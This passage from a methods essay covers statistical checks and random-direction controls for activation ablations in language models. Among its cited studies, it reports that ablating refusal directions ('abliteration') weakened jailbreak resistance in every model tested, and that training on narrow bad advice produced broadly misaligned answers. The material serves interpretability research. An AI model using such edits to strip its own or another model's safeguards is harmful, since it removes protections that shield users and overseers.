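*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant result is consistent both with two methods being equivalent and with too little data to tell them apart. Yet researchers often call an intervention harmless because a test found no significant drop in performance. Goyal and Daumé report that one method lowered the MMLU accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 7 points, from a baseline of 55%, and that the drop was not significant. If the 95% confidence interval around that drop is symmetric and includes zero, it also includes a drop of 14 points.

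Verifying harmlessness requires evidence that the harm is smaller than the margin. For each document, the researcher subtracts the original model's average loss from the altered model's. If these differences have mean r and standard deviation s over n documents, a one-sided 95% upper bound on the true mean is approximately

U = r + 1.645 s/√n

The dose passes if U is below the margin. If the true rise equals the margin, the dose passes only about 5% of the time. U is large when there is little data, so a small experiment tends to fail the check.

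Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) distinguishes it from an equivalence test, which also requires that the new method not be better by more than the margin. A check for harm needs only the upper bound, although a large fall in neutral-text loss would be strange enough to investigate.

The unit of sampling is the document because tokens in the same document are not independent. If an ablation damages the model's handling of legal language, it will probably raise the loss on hundreds of tokens in one contract. Counting each token as separate evidence would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Comparing the two models on the same documents makes the estimate more precise by removing differences in difficulty between documents. In Singh's calculation for MMLU, ignoring this pairing would raise the number of questions needed from 2,164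 to 7,727.

### Choosing the margin

There is no standard margin for ablations, and researchers in neighbouring fields often state none. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original and found that none had declared a numerical margin in advance. A margin chosen after the results are known can be made wide enough for almost any result to pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, applied a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion, after its main results were known, and all five effects fell within it. The paper rightly calls this analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established that 7 points was negligible.

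*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing the margin on a practical requirement or a known level of noise instead of a round number. For an ablation, the margin could be the rise in loss from a change most people accept as harmless, such as storing the weights at slightly lower precision.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) sets its margin at half the improvement that an established method achieves or twice the standard error of the original model's score, whichever is larger. The standard error term keeps the margin from becoming unrealistically tight, but a smaller or noisier test has a larger standard error, which can result in a wider margin.

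Reporting U itself is also useful because readers with stricter standards can then apply them. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether models can report on their own computation, similarly calculates the tightest margin that its data support instead of choosing one. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but someone selecting a dose still has to decide where to stop.

### Directions that are quiet on neutral text

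The main weakness of the procedure is that a strong ablation can pass the check whatever it does to behaviour prompts. If c is the neutral-text mean and the coefficient hardly varies on neutral text, even full ablation makes only a tiny change there. This is probably common, because researchers usually fit a target direction to separate examples of a behaviour from other text.

In the invented example, full ablation has a size of 4 on neutral text and 13 on behaviour prompts. Suppose the loss on neutral text rises by 0.0003 × size² and the researcher has set a margin of 0.02 nats per token. Full ablation then raises the loss by 0.0003 × 4² = 0.0048, well within the margin. But this only shows that an edit of size 4 is harmless, and the experiment will use one of size 13 on behaviour prompts.

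One remedy is to use prompts on the same topic that don't call for the behaviour. If the behaviour is asking for clarification, these could be the same requests with the missing details supplied. The model produces the resulting activations naturally, and they are probably more similar to those on behaviour prompts than those on encyclopaedia text would be. But the coefficient may be low on these prompts too, which would again make the check too easy. If the coefficient is high, the direction may partly represent the topic. Either way, the researcher should report the size of the edit on these prompts alongside the loss.

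The other remedy is to push neutral text by the size seen on behaviour prompts:

h' = h − αsv

Here s is the root-mean-square size of full ablation on behaviour prompts, which is 13 in the example. If the ablation covers several layers, each needs its own s, taken from a run in which all the edits are active. This forced-size check gives very different results:

| Dose α | Size on neutral text | Rise in loss | Forced size | Rise in loss at forced size |
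|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.0012 | 6.5 | 0.0127 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.0027 | 9.75 | 0.0285 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0048 | 13 | 0.0507 |

Only the dose of 0.5 stays within the margin at the forced size. Suppose the second half of the neutral text has 200 documents, and the rise there again has a mean of 0.0127, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across documents. Then U = 0.0127 + 1.645 × 0.03/√200, or about 0.016, which is below 0.02, so 0.5 becomes the main dose. The researcher also reports results at full dose, stating that the full dose passes the ordinary check but fails the forced-size one.

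With only ten documents, the same mean and standard deviation would give no significant difference from zero, and a careless researcher might call the dose harmless. But the upper bound would be about 0.03 (using the slightly wider interval appropriate to such a small sample), so the dose would fail. With 200 documents, the rise is clearly greater than zero but small enough for the dose to pass. Similarly, *NOLLI* (2026), which compares language models on English and Korean puzzles, reports statistically detectable differences between the languages for four models, but none exceeded 4.8 points, against a margin of 10.

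The forced-size check is strict. On behaviour prompts, full ablation moves the average coefficient from 32 to 20, which is ordinary for neutral text. The forced push moves the average on neutral text from 20 to 7, more than three standard deviations below the mean. The model may rarely have seen such values in training, so some of the rise in loss may come from the unusual value rather than the size of the edit. Pushing neutral text the other way would help separate these explanations, because it moves the average to 33, close to that on behaviour prompts. Passing the forced-size check is therefore good evidence against general harm, but failing it is weaker evidence of harm on the behaviour prompts, so it makes sense to run both remedies and keep reporting results at full dose.

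Some researchers fix the size in advance instead of searching for it. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) follows earlier work in setting the added vector to about 15% of the activation's length. In the invented example, 15% of the typical distance of 64 is 9.6, which would raise the loss by about 0.028 and fail the neutral-text check. A fixed percentage is a sensible starting point, but how much harm it does depends on the model and the direction.

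### Side effects that narrow checks miss

Even a well-designed check covers only certain texts and measures, and several studies have found effects outside them. Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven models toward truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic language. In one method, they rotated each activation, without changing its length, until its cosine similarity with the concept direction reached a target.

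| Target similarity | Perplexity ratio on Wikipedia text | Change in task score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | +1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | +6.7 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | +3.5 |

Someone looking only at the task score would choose a target of 0.5, where perplexity was eight times its normal value. Even at 0.7, where the models could barely predict ordinary text, the task score was better than without steering. The same target also harmed some models more than others. At 0.5, perplexity for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was 19.2 times its normal value. These edits are much more drastic than most ablations, but they show that general harm can't be judged from success on the behaviour.

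Goyal and Daumé also found side effects that perplexity and MMLU missed. They divide specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target, into three kinds. General specificity means preserving fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means preserving closely related behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to stop refusals of harmless ones. Robust specificity means preserving that related behaviour even under unusual conditions, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

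One of Goyal and Daumé's five methods ablated a direction for mistaken refusals, adjusted to overlap less with the direction for justified ones. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MMLU accuracy fell by 1 point, accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 2 points, and the safety score on plainly harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.94. When jailbreaks were added to the requests, the safety score fell from 0.55 to 0.30. All five methods weakened resistance to jailbreaks in all four models. Goyal and Daumé attribute this to jailbreaks making the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, which the methods push toward compliance.

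The pattern also appeared in a task unrelated to refusal. Goyal and Daumé altered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own knowledge when the two conflicted. For the same Llama model, the ablation lowered accuracy on questions without a passage by 3 points. When the passage was about the right topic but irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell by 22 points, from 46%. An ablation that looks harmless on one kind of prompt can therefore do considerable harm on a slightly different one.

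In the draft study *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) tested whether removing a model's refusal direction had side effects on decisions unrelated to refusal. The study compared two open-weight models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, with public versions whose refusal direction a third party had removed. Each model read the same briefings and predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. The original models never refused to answer, so there were no refusals to remove.

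The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła calculated the intervals by resampling whole weeks. Stated confidence fell very slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. The altered Qwen followed the instructions about format and content as well as the original did, and the altered Gemma was only slightly worse, so a check of basic competence would not have detected the change in judgement. An average over tokens might not have either, because the choice between rise and fall is only a small part of each response.

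The study covers one task in one language, and the third party's exact procedure is not public. It also doesn't compare the edit with removing another direction, so it can't show that the refusal direction in particular was responsible. This matters less for checking harmlessness, because an edit that changes unrelated judgements has side effects whatever their cause. In a test of whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour, such a shift could also change the behaviour indirectly. For example, a model that has become more optimistic might ask fewer clarifying questions because it rates its first guess as more likely to be right. It therefore helps to include some neutral tasks that call for judgement, and to describe the edit as harmless only on the texts and measures checked.

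### Directions that all language uses

One objection is that some directions can never pass this check. For example, a direction that distinguishes singular from plural nouns probably matters in almost every sentence. Removing enough of it to affect the behaviour would also raise the loss on neutral text, so the procedure seems to reject the direction because the model uses it.

Such a direction may fail the neutral-text check at every useful dose. The behaviour may still depend on the direction, but this ablation can't show whether the dependence is direct or indirect. For example, a model needs grammar to ask a clarifying question, so damaging its grammar will reduce the number of good questions. That dependence would be real, but it would reveal little about how the model decides to ask.

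If the ablation fails this check with c set to zero, setting c to the neutral-text mean instead may solve the problem. Editing fewer layers may also help. Each new version needs a check on fresh text with the original margin.

If the direction still fails, the researcher can report the behaviour and the measured harm at each dose, then compare the results with those from ablating other directions that disturb neutral text equally, as measured by KL. If ablating the target direction changes the behaviour no more than ablating the others does, the experiment gives no evidence that the target direction has a special role in the behaviour.

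## Building a random-direction control of equal size

A random-direction control repeats the ablation with a randomly drawn direction r in place of the target direction v. To draw r, a researcher takes one number from a standard normal distribution for each of the d dimensions of the residual stream and divides the resulting vector by its length. Every direction is equally likely because the probability density of the vector before division depends only on its length. Drawing the numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 doesn't work, because every entry is then positive and the vectors all point roughly the same way, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 between any two.

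In a space of thousands of dimensions, r is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) drew its random directions from a normal distribution in this way, and in Qwen3-4B their cosine similarity to the direction it studied was about 0 ± 0.02. This matches the expected spread of 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for that model's 2,560 dimensions.

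Giving r a length of one makes it a fair control for adding directions, since adding 5r changes an activation by exactly as much as adding 5v. But ablation removes whatever the activation already has along a direction, which is usually much less for r than for v, so matching their lengths doesn't make r a fair control for ablation.

### How much a random direction carries

Let x be an activation measured from the neutral-text mean, and let L be its length. If c is the neutral-text mean of h·r, the coefficient along r is x·r. Its square, averaged over all possible draws of r, is

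E[(x·r)²] = Σ xᵢ² E[rᵢ²] + Σ xᵢxⱼ E[rᵢrⱼ]

where the second sum runs over pairs of different dimensions. That sum is zero, because flipping the sign of any entry of r gives an equally likely direction. The squared entries of r add up to 1 and no dimension is special, so each has an expected value of 1/d. This leaves

E[(x·r)²] = L²/d

The derivation assumes nothing about the activations. With c set to zero, the same formula holds if L is the length of h itself.

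In the invented example, activations typically lie at a distance of 64 from the neutral mean and d is 4,096, so the root-mean-square coefficient along a random direction is 64/√4,096 = 1. At α = 0.5, the random edit has size 0.5, compared with 6.5 for the target edit on behaviour prompts. If loss rises with the square of the size for both, the target edit raises loss 169 times as much as the random edit. We would learn almost nothing about the target from finding that the random edit doesn't change the behaviour.

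L²/d is an average over draws. If a few directions hold most of the variance in the activations, the value for a single draw can be well above or below that average, so the researcher still has to measure the size of the edit for each r.

Real measurements show a similar gap. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) fitted a direction to annotated scores in each of five sets of text representations. The fitted directions accounted for between 1.63 and 4.82% of the total variance. Random directions averaged between 0.049 and 0.259%, and in every set the fitted direction exceeded all 500 random draws. The target in the invented example accounts for 13²/64², or 4.1%, of the squared distance from the neutral mean on behaviour prompts, which is within the range of the fitted directions.

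This limits what unmatched controls in published work can show. *Geometric Evolution Maps* measured how far an ablation reduced the separation between examples with and without a concept. For each concept and model, it compared the concept direction with ten random unit vectors, whose effects were close to zero. The comparison shows that projecting out an arbitrary direction is not enough, but this result was almost certain because a random direction contains only about 1/d of the squared separation.

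In Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions, the random ablation changed the wording of most responses, but it may still have been tiny. Activations in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 dimensions, so the component along a random direction is typically about 1% of the activation's length. A small edit can change which of two nearly tied words comes next early in a response, and the rest of the response may then differ. Changed wording shows that a control ran, but it is weak evidence that the control was as large as the target edit.

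A probe direction can also hold less of the activations' squared length than a random direction, because a probe is trained to separate two classes and activations may vary very little along the direction it finds. The small models in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* have a residual stream of only 64 dimensions, so a single random direction holds 1.6% of the squared length on average. If the probe directions held less than that, it would help explain why removing them did less harm than removing random ones. That result also held at α = 0.5 and α = 1.5.

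### What "equal" can mean

Researchers describe controls as matched when they have made quite different quantities equal. Each choice excludes a different explanation of the target's effect:

| Quantity the control matches | Explanation it excludes | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the direction vector | Ablating any one direction has this effect | How much of the activation the edit removes |
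| Rank (number of dimensions removed) | Losing this many dimensions has this effect | How much of the activation the edit removes |
| Size at each token | Moving the activations this far has this effect | Whether the edit removes something or adds it |
| Energy | Removing any direction that holds this much of the activation has this effect | Which tokens change most, and what the direction represents |

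Energy is the squared coefficient along a direction, averaged over tokens. It equals the squared size of a full ablation, and it equals the variance if c is the mean on the same text. *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026), a paper on efficient fine-tuning, defines the energy of a subspace the same way, as the expected squared length of the part of an activation that lies in it. The directions with the most energy are the leading eigenvectors of the activations' second-moment matrix. Their advantage over a random subspace comes from anisotropy, the tendency of activations to extend further in some directions than in others.

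Matching only the vector's length is the weakest option. *SteerCheck* (2026) says that a uniformly random direction "preserves nothing but scale", and in an ablation it doesn't preserve even the scale of the edit. It therefore helps to state what each control holds constant and what it doesn't, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does for each of its comparison directions.

The first random controls for erasing information from language models matched the number of directions removed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides. This often meant removing hundreds of directions, so for comparison they removed the same number of random ones. If the random removal did less harm, they concluded that the targeted directions were important for predicting words. Otherwise, they concluded that there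 was no evidence that the model used the property.

For broad parts of speech such as noun and verb, removing 264 targeted directions cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing 264 random ones cut it only to 89.7%. For the starts of phrases, targeted removal did slightly less harm than random removal, although a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy. The comparison was less useful for grammatical dependencies, which took 738 directions to remove, because removing that many random directions already cut accuracy to 12%, leaving little room for targeted removal, at 7%, to cut it further. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) later argued that random removals vary too much for a single one to serve as the baseline.

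Rank-matching is still common. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) added vectors that change how models describe their own attitude to risk. Removing twelve directions associated with superficial cues abolished the effect of these vectors in all four models, while removing twelve random directions left a median of 99% of it. This shows that losing twelve dimensions isn't enough by itself to abolish the effect, but losing twelve dimensions that the activations use heavily might be.

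### The persona-subspace study

Nadaf (2026) acknowledges this limitation in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Training a chat model on narrow bad advice, such as reckless medical tips, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf looked for a cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. He ran the model on identical responses after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a subspace of up to four dimensions at each of three layers.

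Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while projecting this persona subspace out of the residual stream. Afterwards, 0.0% of responses were broadly misaligned, compared with 27.7% without the projection and 27.5% with a random subspace of the same rank projected out. In a test closer to ordinary ablation, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from an already trained model as it generated text. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment, while removing a random subspace eliminated none.

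Nadaf points out that the random control matched the rank, the layers and the operation, but not the share of the activation removed. With 5,120 dimensions, a random subspace of rank four holds about 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of the activation's squared length. The persona subspace almost certainly held more. Nadaf had planned to rely mainly on adding the subspace, instead of removing it, if the median coefficient along every one of its directions was below 5% of the activation's typical scale. That condition was not met, so at least one direction reached 5%, compared with a typical 1/√5,120, or about 1.4%, for a random direction.

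The persona subspace may therefore have a special role in misalignment, or removing any subspace that the model uses as heavily may prevent it. Nadaf notes that a control matched on usage could distinguish these explanations, but did not run one. Loss of fluency is an unlikely explanation, because the average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so the projection affected more than the broad misalignment.

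### Redirecting the target's edit

One way to match size is to measure the amount that the ablation would remove along v and subtract that amount along r instead:

h' = h − α(h·v − c)r

This edit is exactly as large as the target edit at every token, and it leaves the coefficient along v almost unchanged. If the cosine similarity between r and v is 1/64, a half dose reduces that coefficient by less than 1%. Subtracting r's component along v and then rescaling r to length one prevents even this small reduction.

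The disadvantage is that this control adds a component instead of removing one. On behaviour prompts, the target edit moves the average coefficient along v from 12 above the neutral mean to 6 above it, which is closer to ordinary text. The redirected edit moves the average coefficient along r from about 0 to −6, though the usual spread along r is only 1. Later layers may never have received such a value during training. If that does extra harm, the control will make the target's specific effect look smaller than it is. The control could also make that effect look larger than it is, because r may have little effect on later layers.

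Ablating at several layers makes the edit sizes harder to match. Each half ablation of the target removes half of what the last one left, so in the example five of them remove about 11.6 in total from the average coefficient of 12. The redirected edit leaves the coefficient along v at 12, so reapplying the formula at each layer would subtract 6 every time, or 30 in total. The researcher can avoid this by recording the amounts removed in the target run and reusing them in the control run. This works token by token on fixed text, but in free generation the two responses soon diverge, so only the average size at each layer can be matched.

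Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rescale random edits in a similar way as a control in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They studied whether models trained on images use visual representations even when solving problems given only in words. In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction between the average text token and the average image token at one layer cut accuracy on following written navigation instructions by 27.6 points, but raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points.

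Ablating the image–text direction might do harm only because the direction holds a lot of the activation. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared it with random directions matched on the energy removed, using a block of eight early layers. They subtracted the change in accuracy on spatial tasks from the change on symbolic ones, so a positive score means more harm to spatial reasoning. The image–text direction scored 15.2 points, while the matched controls averaged −1.9 with a spread of 3.6. Elsewhere the paper gives a score of 32.0 for the same block, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both scores are far outside the spread of the controls.

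### Removing many random dimensions

A control can also reach the right size by genuinely removing a component, if it removes enough of them. Each random dimension has a mean squared coefficient of L²/d, so k perpendicular ones have a total of kL²/d. Setting this equal to s², the squared size of full target ablation, gives

k = d(s/L)²

In the invented example, k = 4,096 × (13/64)² = 169. Removing half of the activation's component in 169 random dimensions produces an edit of size 6.5 on behaviour prompts. To draw these dimensions, the researcher fills a matrix of 4,096 rows and 169 columns with normal random numbers, then makes the columns perpendicular to each other and of length one, usually by QR decomposition. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) builds random subspaces this way to study changes in a network's weights. It uses the same scaling,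 in which a K-dimensional subspace of a P-dimensional space captures about √(K/P) of a random vector's length.

The drawback is that the two edits differ greatly in rank. The target edit halves one coefficient, while the random-subspace edit reduces the coefficient along a typical direction by about 2% and adds a little noise to it. Many small losses may harm a model less than one large loss, so this control could be too weak.

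*Amnesic Probing* found that removing 36 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional space, or 4.7% of the dimensions, lowered its word-prediction accuracy only from 94.00% to 93.75%. Removing 133 lowered it to 92.56%. The harm became severe only when most of the space was gone, with accuracy falling to 56% after 585 directions were removed. These removals came just before the final prediction, so no later layers used the damaged vectors, and a removal in the middle of a model could do more harm.

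Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, also matched size by varying how many directions they removed. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, engages the same concepts as its direct answer. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. For each question, they found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned first. They removed these shared features from the direct-answer run and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

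Two of the controls removed randomly chosen unshared features, as many as there were shared features. Another added unshared features to the removed set in random order until the removed vector was as long as the one for the shared features, within a set tolerance. Unlike matching the number of features, matching the length rules out the possibility that only the length of the removed vector matters.

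The length-matched control lowered the probability by 0.017 to 0.173 across models and tasks, although Wang and colleagues describe the effects of all these controls as about zero. This hardly affects the conclusion for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, because removing the shared features lowered the probability by 0.924 and the control lowered it by 0.139. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, the figures were 0.371 and 0.173, so the control had nearly half the effect of removing the shared features. On mathematics problems, they were 0.037 and 0.023.

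A control of equal size may also be hard to build. In their results for Llama on ARC-Easy, an average of 13.5 features were shared and only 5.2 others were active in the direct answer. Those few would have to be unusually large for their sum to be as long as the sum of the shared features. A control drawn from such a small pool may not reach the required size, so researchers should report the size it reached.

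### Finding a direction with similar energy

A third option is to ablate a single direction that already holds as much of the activation as the target does. In the invented example, it would need a mean squared coefficient of 169 on behaviour prompts. Drawing uniformly random directions until one qualifies is hopeless, since their average is 1. A researcher can instead start from the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Suppose that one of them, a, has an energy of 500, and that a random direction b has an energy of 1 and is perpendicular to and uncorrelated with it. The mixture

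r = a cos θ + b sin θ

has energy 500 cos²θ + sin²θ, which equals 169 when cos²θ is about 0.34.

Like the target ablation, this control removes one existing component, and it removes the same amount on average. But directions with a lot of energy are likely to mean something. They may track the topic, the language or the position in the text, and removing one may change the behaviour because the model uses it. The control would then no longer measure the effect of a meaningless disturbance. It would make the test stricter, but if ablating the target had no larger effect than the control, that wouldn't show that the target is unimportant.

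There are also few such directions to choose from. The energies of any full set of perpendicular directions sum to L², or 4,096 in the example, so at most 24 of them can have an energy of 169 each. Controls drawn from so few directions will overlap with one another, and perhaps with the target.

Two edits with equal energy can also act differently. On behaviour prompts, the average shift of 12 contributes 144 of the target's energy of 169, and variation between tokens contributes the other 25. If v is the difference of means between behaviour prompts and neutral text, a direction perpendicular to v has no average shift, so all of a perpendicular control's energy must come from variation. The target edit pushes nearly every behaviour token the same way, while the control pushes some tokens one way and some the other.

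The options compare as follows at α = 0.5 in the invented example:

| Edit | Dimensions edited | Size on behaviour prompts | Size on neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ablation | 1 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Plain random ablation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redirected edit | 1 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Random subspace | 169 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Energy-matched direction | 1 | 6.5 | About 6.5 |

The last figure assumes that activations vary equally along the energy-matched direction on both kinds of text. Only the redirected edit matches the target on both, and it is easy to compute, so it is a sensible default. The random-subspace control is worth adding because it has a different weakness. It actually removes components, but it spreads the loss thinly across many directions. If ablating the target changes the behaviour much more than either control does, neither the size of the edit nor the removal of components is enough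 to explain the effect. Energy matching is most useful when the target direction may account for very little of the activation. Jiang, for example, traced a near-zero effect to a direction with no more variance than a random one.

### Equal size does not guarantee equal harm

Two edits that move an activation the same distance can do very different amounts of damage. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared two such edits in Pythia-410M, a small language model. One turned each activation toward a random perpendicular direction without changing its length, while the other only stretched or shrank it. They matched the distances exactly and applied both edits at every token in eight middle layers, where activations typically have lengths of 15 to 25.

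| Distance moved | Rise in loss from turning | Rise in loss from rescaling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 | 1.4 |

The ratio shrank at larger distances, probably because the loss from turning was approaching a ceiling. Turning may have caused more loss than rescaling partly because normalisation removes changes in length, but not in direction, before the next module reads the activation. In the runs with a distance of 5, the difference from the original activations grew to 123.8 by the final layer after turning and to 38.9 after rescaling.

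That cannot be the whole explanation, because TinyLlama also normalises the length of its activations, using a slightly different formula, yet in that model rescaling did about five times more harm than turning at small distances. The ranking also depended on the measure. At a distance of 5 in Pythia, turning raised the loss far more than rescaling did, but rescaling cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 69.1%, while turning cut it only to 87.9%.

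Turning an activation and rescaling it are not ablations, and they differ from each other more than two directions do. But Nadaf also found a large difference between directions after adding either a persona direction or a random one of equal length to the original model's activations. When the added vector was 30% as long as a typical activation, nearly all responses remained coherent in both cases. At 50%, only 4.7% were coherent with the persona direction, compared with 86.9% with the random one. Some of the extra damage may be related to what the direction represents, but a control matched only on size can't separate that from general disruption.

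Random directions can also have effects of their own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories toward or away from events in a category labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the measure of social events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. At the lower of those strengths, steering toward social events scored 23.7 points above the random control, and steering away scored 17.8 points below it. Compared with no steering, the rise was about 17 points and the fall about 24, so the choice of baseline changes which effect looks larger.

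Controls therefore need the same neutral-text check as the target ablation. Each should run on the same documents, with the same measures of harm, at both its ordinary size and the forced size of 6.5. The forced-size comparison matters especially for the random-subspace and energy-matched controls, which make larger edits than the target on neutral text. At the example's rate of 0.0003 × size², they would raise the loss by 0.0127, compared with 0.0012 for the target, just because their edits are larger.

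Suppose that one random direction in the invented example raises neutral-text loss by 0.0508 at the forced size, which is four times the target's increase and well above the margin of 0.02. If the behaviour also changes under that control, the cause may be general damage that the target ablation doesn't do. Subtracting the control's change from the target's would then understate the specific effect. If the loss increase grows with the square of size, halving the edit to 3.25 would reduce it to 0.0127, the same as the target's. The researcher can then report the control both at equal size and at equal loss increase.

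Discarding the controls that fail the check would bias the comparison, because the remaining random directions would be the ones that happen to do little, making the target look more special. It is better to keep every random direction and rescale them all by the same rule, using only neutral text to set the new sizes.

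## Comparison directions stricter than random ones

A random direction can be a weak control even when the edit along it is as large as the edit along the target direction. This is because a uniformly random direction has small components across thousands of dimensions, and most of it lies where activations hardly vary and where changes hardly affect the output.

An experiment in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests how little an edit along a random direction may do. The researchers added a vector to the activations of four models to shift the models' judgements of whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Using gradients, they found a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions, depending on the model, in which small changes most affect the choice between the answer letters A, B and C. Only 15.4% of the vector's squared length lay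 in this subspace, but that part alone produced 96.3% of its effect on which letter the model favoured. A uniformly random vector would have less than 0.5% of its squared length there.

Gao and colleagues also added random vectors from outside the subspace, matched in length to the part of the steering vector that lay outside it. These barely changed the models' answers. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the answer probabilities before and after adding them was 0.0017, compared with 0.110 for the full steering vector.

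A random direction still tests whether disturbance alone changes the behaviour, and sometimes it does. In *SteerCheck*, a vector added at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B was meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. It raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 on the study's scale. Random directions, at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, raised it by 1.12 on average. A random direction and its opposite are equally likely, so if reversing a vector reversed its effect, this average would be about zero. Most of the 1.12 therefore probably came from disturbance, and without the control, researchers could easily have mistaken a gain of that size for the effect of a concept. Reversing the sycophancy vector lowered the preference by 3.90, nearly as much as the original vector raised it, so most of that vector's effect came from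 something other than disturbance.

Stricter controls keep some property of the target that a uniformly random direction lacks.

### Directions along which activations vary

One family of comparison directions is built from the leading principal components of the activations. The researcher multiplies each of the first k components by a random number from a normal distribution, adds the results and scales the sum to length one. Comparing against these directions can rule out the explanation that editing any direction along which activations vary a lot would have the same effect.

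These controls can overlap heavily with the target. If a share p of v's squared length lies in the k-dimensional subspace, a random unit vector from that subspace has an average squared cosine of p/k with v. *SteerCheck* used k = 8, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.338, which implies that about 90% of the target's squared length lay in the eight leading components. A uniformly random direction would have almost none of its length there. Using more components reduces the overlap, but it also includes directions along which activations vary less.

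The second family keeps all the dimensions and gives more weight to those with more variation. Gao and colleagues used a convenient formula for drawing these directions:

r ∝ Σ εᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the i-th stored activation minus the average, and each εᵢ is an independent normal random number. A direction drawn this way has the same covariance as the activations, up to scale, and requires no further runs of the model. Comparing against it can rule out the explanation that editing any direction typical of the activations would have the same effect.

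The weighting can greatly change a control's energy. In the invented example, the energies along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 4,096. Suppose that ten of these directions have an energy of 200 each and the other 4,086 share the rest equally. A uniformly random direction still has an average energy of 1, but a covariance-drawn one averages more than 90, compared with 169 for the target. A plain ablation along a covariance-drawn direction is therefore much closer in size to the target ablation than one along a uniformly random direction.

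*What Would Falsify It?* is the only one of the four main studies in this section that ablates a direction instead of adding one. It tested whether a model draws on the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer. Each prompt said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The study fitted directions for which option the expert had chosen and set the component along them to zero, at one layer and one token position.

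The outcome was how far ablating the direction moved the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation toward what they would have been if the expert had named a different option. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablation moved them 0.28% of the way, a tiny effect, but one whose confidence interval excluded zero. Covariance-drawn directions had clearly less effect in all three sets of random draws, although their edits were about 1.9 times as large. This control alone would have made the direction look special.

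### Directions refitted on shuffled labels

A shuffled-label control uses the same examples and fitting method as the target, but assigns the labels at random. It rules out the possibility that the method would find an equally effective direction in these examples whatever the labels were.

In Llama-3.2-3B, directions fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the target direction's effect. Their typical edit was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the target's, so size doesn't explain the result. The target direction failed the test set in advance, which required the upper confidence limit on this share to be below 50%. Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so the control differed from the target in more than its labels.

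A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the same test when the study replaced the component with its value from the alternative prompt. But the target's edits there were roughly three times as large as those of the shuffled controls and twelve times as large as those of the covariance-drawn ones, so the larger edits alone might explain the result.

How strict the shuffled control is depends on whether the examples come in pairs. Suppose that the target is a difference of means between two unpaired groups of equal size. Shuffling the labels then adds up activations with random plus and minus signs, which is almost the same as the covariance formula above, with coin flips in place of normal numbers. With paired examples, the target is instead the average of the differences dᵢ between the two activations in each pair. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of dᵢ, so the control is

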